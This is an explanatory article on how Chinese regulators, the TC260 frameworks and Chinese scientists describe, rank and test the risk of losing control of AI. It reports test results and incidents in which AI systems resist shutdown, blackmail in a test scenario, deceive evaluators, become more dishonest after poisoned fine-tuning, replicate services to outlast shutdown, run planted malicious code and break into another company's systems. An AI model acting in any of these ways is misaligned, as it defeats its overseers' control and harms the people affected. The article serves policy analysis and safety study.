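# How Chinese officials and scientists describe the risk of losing control of AI

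## Chinese terms, policy bodies and the first framework of 2024

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system does not run as people intend, or that people can no longer oversee and stop it. The central Chinese official text on this risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a catalogue of AI dangers and remedies from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The framework is guidance, not law, and the committee issued new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. Chinese officials have also spoken about the risk at home and abroad, and prominent Chinese scientists have warned about it. Three of the Chinese words that matter most for reading the framework have no neat English equivalents.

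### Shikong, kekong and anquan

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry on it in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li found no established definition of the word for AI in the Chinese literature, so he started from its everyday meaning, the absence of control. The entry separates two dimensions of *shikong*: a thing stops working by its set rules or as people want, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. The first can happen without the second. For example, a delivery robot that keeps driving into a wall is not running as anyone intended, but a passer-by can still switch it off. An official who warns of *shikong* may mean only this kind of malfunction.

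*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is the standard policy word for technology that stays under human direction, and often under the state's. It was in common use well before anyone in government wrote about AI seizing power. The preface to TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) cites Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to ensure "the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". In June 2019 the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, set up by the science ministry, put "secure and controllable" among eight principles for AI. The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 list "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) as one of six basic requirements, according to *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), a reprint of the release notice.

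In Chinese writing on AI, "control" can mean human control over machines or China's control over its own technology. The phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", has the second meaning and describes technology that China can build and run without relying on foreign suppliers. Both meanings can appear on the same page. The abstract of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) names the uncontrollability of a machine's "autonomous consciousness" as one of three sources of danger from human-level AI, along with models that nobody can explain and unreliable algorithms and hardware. The journal ran the paper under a theme heading about AI safety and "independent and controllable" development.

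*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble in translation because it covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the AI field mostly use "safety" for harm that a system causes through its own faults or behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers. The English translation of the 2019 white paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes a note on this and uses "security" wherever the choice was debatable. In September 2024 TC260 chose "safety" for the English title of its framework, but the state news agency Xinhua headlined its report *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), and China Daily (2024) wrote of "artificial intelligence security". TC260 also uses both words in the English text of the framework, where the opening principles refer to a vision of "sustainable security" and, two lines later, to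 defusing "AI safety risks".

The words "AI Safety" on the cover may therefore mislead English readers into expecting a document about dangerous machines, when most of the framework concerns other things. The risks TC260 lists include threats to "ideological security", leaks of work secrets by careless officials, and foreign export restrictions on chips. Loss of control is also listed, but the word anquan in the title does not imply that the framework gives it special emphasis.

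### TC260 and the force of its documents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works under the CAC, although the Standardization Administration formally set it up. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, the committee works out with industry experts how companies should carry out cybersecurity policy set by higher authorities. In 2023, for example, the CAC issued measures on generative AI, and TC260 followed with a standard on building a "clean" training dataset, free of sensitive political content.

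As that example shows, TC260 cannot make law, but companies that must comply with a binding CAC measure will look to the committee's standard to learn how. The 2024 version of the framework (Framework 1.0 from here on) had no such measure behind it. The China Media Project describes it as "more a roadmap — or even a wishlist" for how the authorities want industry to think. TC260 itself spoke of "essential technical guidance", China Daily reported. The AI ethics guidelines that TC260 published in May 2026 also create no new rules, according to the summary in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards.

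The framework is non-binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than happens with the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. There is some evidence for this. Four months after Framework 1.0 came out, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the year. However, labelling has little to do with loss of control, and Sheehan and Singer also point out that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The framework can therefore list a risk long before any standard covers it.

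The intended audience affects how seriously to take the text. TC260 wrote that it drew up Framework 1.0 to implement a Chinese diplomatic initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others, and it supplied an official English version. But it released the document at a domestic event, China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, where Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, counted it among the government's "landmark achievements", as MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported. Sheehan and Singer, writing about the 2025 version, which was released the same way, judge its audience to be mainly domestic: standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. If they are right, the risk list is better evidence of what Chinese officials think than a text written for foreigners would be, though still weak evidence of how they rank the risks.

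### Human control in Chinese texts before 2024

TC260's white paper of 2019 has a passage on the "emergence" and "autonomy" of algorithms. TC260 wrote there that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from vast amounts of unlabelled data without programmers stepping in. The passage describes the "black box" problem, that people cannot explain results produced in this way, and is not a warning about machines that improve themselves. The committee added that autonomy in "today's weak AI" mainly means that intelligent behaviour organises itself, and did not suggest that such systems might resist their operators.

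The rest of the white paper supports this. TC260 defined controllability as the ability to control AI assets to prevent people from abusing AI, deliberately or accidentally, and included the ability to test a system and predict its behavior. The danger in that definition comes from human users. Elsewhere the committee noted that systems that keep learning after deployment may behave unpredictably, and it called weapons that choose their own targets a grave threat. It also held that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity", as one would expect from a cybersecurity committee whose co-authors included Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba.

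By 2023 the subject had moved into diplomacy. China took part in the UN Security Council's first debate on AI that July, and in November it signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. The most important text for the framework was the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, or Global AI Governance Initiative, released in October. In it the Chinese government lists controllability (可控性) with safety, reliability and fairness as qualities that countries should keep improving. In a later paragraph it calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, make data more truthful and accurate, and ensure that AI stays always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The initiative doesn't explain how control might fail, and it also includes demands that no country manipulate opinion abroad or obstruct another's AI development. But it makes developers responsible for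 keeping AI under control more clearly than Framework 1.0 does.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an AI "safety supervision and regulation system" in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term policy. The China Media Project saw the framework, released seven weeks later, as a first indication of what that system might look like.

### What Framework 1.0 has on loss of control

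TC260 divided AI risks into "inherent" and "application" risks, with thirteen entries in each category. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems such as software and computing hardware. The four groups of application risks are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. The last of the 26 entries, clause 3.2.4(c), is titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

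In a single-sentence clause, TC260 wrote that with the fast development of the technology, there is a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", replicating itself, becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power", and "attempting to seize control from humans". The committee did not explain why a system would do any of this, or which of the five would come first. It listed self-awareness as though it were one more capability, much as Liu and colleagues had treated machine consciousness three years earlier. It did not mention systems that pursue a badly specified goal or deceive their testers, neither of which would require self-awareness.

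The official English is also a little firmer than the Chinese. It has "there is a risk", where the China Media Project's own translation has "it is not ruled out" that AI will do these things and so bring the risk of competing with humans for control. TC260 kept that hedge, *bu paichu* (不排除), in the corresponding sentence of its 2025 version, which Tsinghua CISS quotes in Chinese. Someone who reads only the English could think the committee had judged how likely this is, when it had only left the possibility open.

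The clause is the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and the upheaval that AI may bring to traditional views of "employment, fertility, and education". TC260 had already used ethics as a heading in January 2021, when it issued a guideline on the "ethical security risks" of AI. SESEC summarised that guideline as covering harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, and blurred lines of responsibility. After the framework, CCID's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by a government research institute, also counted loss of control (失控性风险) as one of five ethical risks of AI. So the label "ethical" need not mean that the committee thought the danger minor or remote. The clause's position among *application* risks is harder to defend. By TC260's own account, AI risks stem either from technical flaws or from misuse, abuse and malicious use. If a system copied itself without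 instructions, that behaviour would come from the model and its training rather than from misuse, so it would belong with the risks from technical flaws.

The phrase "loss of control" appears in the English text in a different clause, 3.2.2(a), with a different meaning. There TC260 discusses AI in finance, energy, telecommunications, traffic, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. It warns that improper use or an outside attack may cause these systems to slow down, stop or suffer "loss of control", endangering people's lives, property and the stability of the economy. This describes ordinary system failure, not AI pursuing goals of its own. Anyone who searches the English text for "loss of control" will find this clause and miss the one about AI seizing power.

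### The remedy and how well it fits

Framework 1.0 closes with a table in which TC260 matches every risk with technical countermeasures. Four of its rows matter here.

| Risk | Countermeasure | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.2(a): failures in finance, energy, traffic and medicine | 4.2.2(b) | Trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction |
| 3.2.4(a): discrimination and unequal access to AI | 4.2.4(a) | Filter training data and check outputs for discrimination |
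| 3.2.4(b): challenges to the traditional social order | 4.2.4(a) and (b) | Both the anti-discrimination checks and the emergency measures |
| 3.2.4(c): AI becoming uncontrollable | 4.2.4(b) only | Emergency management and control for AI in key sectors |

Clause 4.2.4(b) is the framework's only technical measure against AI seizing control. In it, TC260 asks that AI systems in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures".

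This measure is poorly suited to the danger. An emergency control in a hospital or power grid acts on the system there, but the clause on uncontrollable AI describes a system that gathers outside resources and replicates, and the control would not reach copies on other people's servers. Emergency measures also begin only after something has happened, and they work only while the operators still have command of the system, which they would lose if it seized control. The measure does not require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it can copy itself.

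The measure still has some value. If a grid's operators can disconnect the AI and run the grid by hand, a runaway system can do less damage. But 4.2.4(b) looks far better suited to the ordinary failures in clause 3.2.2(a). The measure listed for those is end-use tracing aimed at weapons makers, which has no evident bearing on a faulty diagnosis or a crashed payment system. 4.2.4(b) is also listed as a response to changing views on marriage-age questions such as fertility, where it is hard to see what an emergency control would switch off. Because the pairings are so loose, the table is poor evidence that anyone at TC260 had thought through a response to loss of control in particular, and the measure may be listed only because each row needed an entry.

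The rest of the document contains better answers, but none is linked to clause 3.2.4(c). TC260 advises developers to devise "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", methods for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values, and to test models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Commercial versions should allow a return to an earlier version. Users in key sectors should make sure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control", and should be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This is the framework's only explicit call for human control, and it is addressed to organisations that buy the system, such as hospitals or ministries. The Global AI Governance Initiative had put that duty on developers a year before.

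The table has a further column for governance measures, which apply to whole groups of risks. Because TC260 classed loss of control as an application risk, the table does not match it with research on explainability, which TC260 hoped would prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", or with the sharing of information about incidents. Both measures are listed beside the inherent risks. The measures for application risks are talent training, public education, international cooperation, traceable services and a tiered system of management. Framework 1.0's most promising idea for preventing loss of control is part of the tiered system, under which the authorities should register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold and demand safeguards from design through to maintenance. TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold.

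## What Chinese scientists and think tanks have said and tested

TC260 did not explain in Framework 1.0 why an AI system would copy itself or try to seize control from people. Some prominent Chinese scientists had already signed texts that gave a reason, and Chinese laboratories have since tested whether current models do such things. A government think tank accepts that the danger exists but ranks it below data leaks from chatbots.

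### Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the red lines

Andrew Yao (姚期智) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In May 2024 the journal Science published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yao and Zhang co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

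The co-authors warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They argued that companies are building systems that plan and act by themselves, and that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, gather resources and copy itself to other servers, because each would make it harder to stop. The argument covers most of what TC260 later listed, and it doesn't require the system to be self-aware. The co-authors asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

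Yao has been blunter on his own. In June 2025 he said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and he called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) repeats them. That memo comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. MIRI collected the quotations to show that China wants to cooperate, so the memo doesn't show how common such views are. Yao also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence "a pivotal moment" for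 the governance of advanced AI in China.

Yao and Zhang have worked out more detailed proposals with foreign scientists. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, things no AI system should do or be able to do. Framework 1.0 came out six months later.

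| Beijing red line | Nearest match in Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Self-replication, in the clause on uncontrollable AI; nothing there on self-improvement |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Acquiring outside resources, seeking power and seizing control, in the same clause |
| Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | A harmful use, to be prevented by tracing the end use of AI systems |
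| Carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses | A harmful use: people abusing AI for cyberattacks |
| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | None |

The first two rows are close. The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register AI models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and TC260 included a similar idea in its tiered management system. These similarities don't show that TC260 borrowed from the scientists, because American rules from 2023 already used a computing threshold and researchers had discussed self-copying AI for years.

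The scientists wrote prohibitions, which a laboratory could in principle test a model against. TC260 instead described a possibility, and nobody knows how to test for one part of it, self-awareness. The scientists' line on deception has no match in the TC260 framework. It is arguably the most important of their five, because a system that can deceive its testers could pass the tests for the other four.

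In Venice in September 2024, Yao, Zhang and others called for a joint global response to possible AI catastrophes. In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, Yao, Hinton and other signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the inclination to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. The signatories asked governments to require evidence of safety from the developers of the most advanced models, to agree on verifiable red lines, and to invest in systems that are safe by design.

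The most recent statement, from London in April 2026, is mostly about people misusing AI. According to Tsinghua AIR, the signatories expected non-state groups with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. They proposed capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, backed by a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone". Loss of control comes up only in the closing paragraph, where they treat the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning of later risks, including "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". The official Chinese translation renders this as the *shikong* of AI systems (人工智能系统的失控), which could also describe a malfunction. The English sense is surely intended, but a Chinese official could read the translation either way.

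There is little evidence that these statements affect policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, lists the Venice and Shanghai texts in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026) as examples of unofficial dialogue, so people close to government have at least read them. Sheehan and Singer say the 2025 version of the framework sets out how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. That suggests expert opinion reaches TC260, but it doesn't show which experts' opinions do.

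### Zeng Yi on superintelligence and on agents

Zeng Yi (曾毅), an AI researcher long at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and now also a professor at Renmin University, has spoken about human extinction more openly than most. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In an interview in March 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". According to MIRI, he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

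Zeng's comments of September 2026 are about existing systems. Chinese media had asked him to explain an incident in July, when OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity exercise and broke into another company's systems. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article from the local broadcaster 青州广电, he said the agents had no wish to hurt anyone. He said that people sometimes solve problems by unethical means, that the AI had learned from the many examples on the internet, and that nobody had trained it well enough not to do the same. He called this the real risk of AI.

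This account is much more useful to a regulator than the comparison with ants. It requires only a goal, a capable system and poor training, not superintelligence or hostility. Zeng also thinks the problem is largely preventable at present. He believes strong guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most such incidents, and says that whether people keep control still depends on how well they guard against the risks. He does not trust companies to do this alone, because they don't fully know the newest risks. He wants neutral bodies between government and industry to look for problems that companies miss. He also thinks that people should keep making some decisions, and that every agent should have its own identity so that investigators can trace what it did.

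Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, said in the same article that the demand for human control had become more concrete at the UN in 2026. Sun said people had earlier discussed some of these risks through scenarios and now had real cases to investigate.

Zeng can also reach the main regulator, the CAC, through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, he led the conference's November 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors included staff from Alibaba and CAICT. The report raised the possibility of losing control as AI approaches superintelligence, and proposed international emergency procedures under which governments could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of a model. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the report could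 shape the CAC's views. It also noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still driving the discussion.

### What the laboratories tested

The best-known Chinese experiment on loss of control came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They gave two openly available models software for running commands on a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%.

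The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. The Beijing red line concerns copying *without* human approval and assistance, but the researchers asked the models to copy themselves and supplied the tools. The models' own files were also already on a machine they were allowed to use. Copying those files and starting a program is ordinary computer administration, and the test did not involve breaking into another server, paying for one or hiding on one. It did show that the technical step of copying was no longer an obstacle, even for models well behind the best of that time.

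A much broader set of tests followed in February 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers deception, "uncontrolled AI R&D" and self-replication, along with cyberattacks and manipulation.

To test for deception, they retrained four open models on a mixture of good instruction data and faulty medical answers. They used the MASK benchmark to check whether each model, under pressure, contradicted the beliefs it had stated when asked neutrally. Even when faulty answers made up only 1% of the mixture, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, compared with the original models. Part of that rise may come from the retraining itself, but a developer could plausibly end up with a deceptive model by accident this way. The benchmark measures lying of any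 kind, so the results aren't evidence that models deceive people to escape control.

The tests of uncontrolled AI research are less closely related to the risk they are named for. Liu, Yu and colleagues define that risk as models that seem to follow their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. One of their earlier experiments does address this, comparing how models answered dangerous requests when they believed they were being evaluated and when they did not. Most behaved acceptably, but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception.

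The new experiments in this category are about agents that learn bad habits. In one, the team gave 11 models a memory of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. The test covered 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, the share of unsafe answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0 to 100% once it had the memory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields. A typical failure was offering unauthorised refunds because refunds had pleased customers before. In another experiment, agents looking for software online found versions with malicious code planted in them, and used them in 82 to 95% of cases. A simple safety reminder cut that figure to about 3% for Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but had no effect on Seed-OSS.

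These are real weaknesses, and the refund case fits Zeng's description of an agent that reaches its goal by unacceptable means. But a careless refund is very different from AI doing research beyond anyone's control, and when an agent runs planted code, a human attacker has caused the failure. The experiments provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI faster, because nobody asked a model to build a better model.

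To test self-replication, the team put 21 model variants, none newer than May 2025, in charge of a service on a cluster of computers. The team told each model to keep its service available, but an automatic process kept shutting down the running copies. Starting more copies of the same service helped only briefly, so the model had to set up a separate service that the process would not shut down. Seven variants did this at least once.

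| Model | Started another copy | Set up a separate service | Tried to run more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The models were following their instructions, although Liu, Yu and colleagues write of "survival strategies" and "existential threats". A human engineer with the same orders might well have set up the same backup. The copies stayed inside the cluster, where the models had permission to work. The team's definition of self-replication includes copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o could not have done that, because their weights stay with the companies that own them. They copied the program that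 calls the model instead. More worrying, the last column of the table shows that the models often took far more computing resources than the job needed. That fits the milder meaning of *shikong*, a system that does not run as people want.

The team concluded that current risks are "manageable" but need closer and continuous monitoring. Agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could rewrite their own core instructions. In one reassuring result, hidden malicious commands fooled all four models tested less often after the researchers gave them one agent's rewritten instructions. The reduction ranged from slight to considerable, and the researchers attributed it to the large amount of talk about security on the site.

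### A medium-to-low priority

The clearest case for ranking loss of control lower among AI risks comes from CAICT, which helps set China's AI standards and runs safety tests on Chinese models. Its *AI Safety/Security Research Report*, released on 24 November 2025, ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. The report's English title comes from *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

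CAICT gave top priority to risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are likely and the technology is widely used, though the harm is fairly low. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) were a "medium-low" priority. CAICT rated these risks as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and considered the technology immature. It still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

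There is a good argument for this order, because inspectors and testers have limited time and some present dangers are easy to measure. When CAICT tested coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. But the ranking has two weaknesses. CAICT groups loss of control with self-awareness, which makes it look more remote than it does in Zeng's account or the Science paper, where a badly chosen goal is enough to cause it. CAICT also counts immature technology as a reason to wait, which suits risks that people can fix after they appear. The scientists who met in London thought loss of control was different, and wanted preparation "before capabilities emerge, rather than after".

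CAICT's low estimate is harder to defend after its own January 2026 report, which has no such ranking and discusses refusal to shut down and deception as problems of current models. The report cites a test by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time in a test scenario where it faced shutdown. It places only AI that surpasses human intelligence, or even becomes self-aware, in the distant future. The rest of the report covers practical measures for industry, including test environments that hide from a model whether it is being evaluated.

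Other Chinese scholars disagree more about the policy response than about the danger. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading, because the technologies work differently and a Cold War frame leaves out every country but China and the United States. They criticize the analogy and the treaties modeled on it, not the idea that AI could escape control. In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported that an expert at a leading national security think tank had listed loss of control alongside the danger that new technology leads great powers to misjudge each other.

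Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the most drastic domestic proposal. He wants a national AI law, followed by a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers do not yet agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

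## How the official texts changed in 2025 and 2026

TC260 rewrote its framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026, changing its description of the loss of control over AI each time. Framework 2.0 added a principle on the subject but still described a machine that becomes self-aware at some future date. Framework 3.0 described things that models had reportedly already done, such as disabling the script meant to shut them down.

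### Framework 2.0 and the leap in intelligence

The new principle in Framework 2.0 is "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Under this principle, TC260 called for strictly preventing runaway risks that threaten humanity's survival and development, in a passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS. TC260 also repeated the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative's demand that AI always stay under human control.

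TC260 also moved the risk of losing control of AI from the application risks, where Framework 1.0 had put it, to a new third class called derivative risks. This class covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Its other risks include falling demand for labour, the electricity and water that computing centres use, and people's emotional dependence on AI products, according to Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). The new classification makes more sense, but TC260 still did not trace the risk to how developers build and train models.

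TC260 added a first step to the scenario, writing that it could not rule out a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in AI's intelligence, beyond what anyone expected. The events that follow are the same as in 2024, from acquiring outside resources to competing with humans for control. The leap explains why the danger might take people by surprise, but not why a more intelligent system would want power. TC260 also made self-awareness more prominent by starting the clause's heading with its "awakening" (觉醒).

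The translations differ on what causes what. In Tsinghua CISS's English version, the leap is "enabling" AI to acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware, which "could drive" it to seek power. The Chinese clause separates these events only with commas, and Jiang translates them as a plain list. Readers of the CISS version may therefore find a theory of power-seeking that the Chinese text doesn't contain.

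Elsewhere in Framework 2.0, TC260 used *shikong* for a different risk, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Models learn some weapons science from their broad training data, and TC260 feared that terrorists could extract this knowledge and make existing arms controls useless. Sheehan and Singer report that one countermeasure is to leave sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data, which would do little about a model that resists its operators.

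### Stop buttons, tests and grades

In 2025 TC260 went well beyond the emergency controls of Framework 1.0. It begins a new appendix on trustworthy AI with loss of control, and calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally trips automatically when something passes a set limit, while one-click control leaves the decision to an operator, but neither helps if the AI system can switch it off.

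TC260 also wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might get out of control. In the English version from Tsinghua CISS, developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese (开发者定期进行测试) has no word for "required", and a non-binding document could not impose such a duty. The passage gives no test result at which a developer should hold a model back.

Risk grading was the other large addition. TC260 proposed five levels, from low to extremely serious, and three criteria for choosing among them: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, which shows how quickly part of the framework could become a standard. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The scheme also suits finished products best. A model still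 being tested in a laboratory has few users and no settled use, so it might get a low grade on two of the three criteria however capable it was.

### How experts read the second version

Official commentary emphasized the new principle. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the treatment of extreme risks among the most important updates. According to Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. His two examples covered both misuse (people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction) and loss of control (AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour).

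Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to Jiang, Wang saw a "major leap" in governance logic, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. This somewhat overstates the change, since the Foreign Ministry had made the same demand two years before. The commentaries do show that the CAC was willing to publicise talk of human survival under its own name. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect evidence of what officials will do.

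Sheehan and Singer think TC260 was writing mainly for domestic readers. This matters because a text for foreigners might include human extinction mainly to sound responsible. Part of their evidence is timing. The UN General Assembly met a week after the release of Framework 2.0, but China used the occasion to launch a plan for international cooperation on using AI instead. They think China wants to lead by example abroad and isn't preparing any particular agreement.

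They also suggest a domestic motive, since AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. Even so, they judge that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions.

### Agents and Xi Jinping's speech

In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase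 most likely refers to an agent malfunctioning or being hijacked by an attacker.

Two months later, Xi Jinping addressed the subject himself at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In Xinhua's official text, the second of his four proposals is to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Near the end, he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English translation, which MIRI quotes, has "constantly refine" where the Chinese has *jishi* (及时), "in good time".

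Xi didn't explain what losing control would look like, and most of the speech is about other things. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. In the paragraph that mentions human control, he also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI. Even so, Chinese officials soon began repeating his line about *shikong*.

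A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much more specific commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It compares the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems that month to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong argues that the agents had no malice and were too narrowly fixed on their task. Zhong therefore considers it insufficient to check that everything an AI says is safe, because hundreds of small steps can add up to something its designers never imagined.

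This is close to Zeng Yi's explanation. Zhong cited both Geoffrey Hinton and the sceptic Yann LeCun, then sided with those who think the risk is real. The commentary also has a political purpose. Zhong blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and said Europe's strict rules hold back innovation, which makes China's policy look like the sensible middle course.

### From a future machine to reported behaviour

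TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters worked under the CAC's guidance and included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. Two weeks earlier, the CAC had announced five main safety risks that AI faces "at present" (当前), according to 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*.

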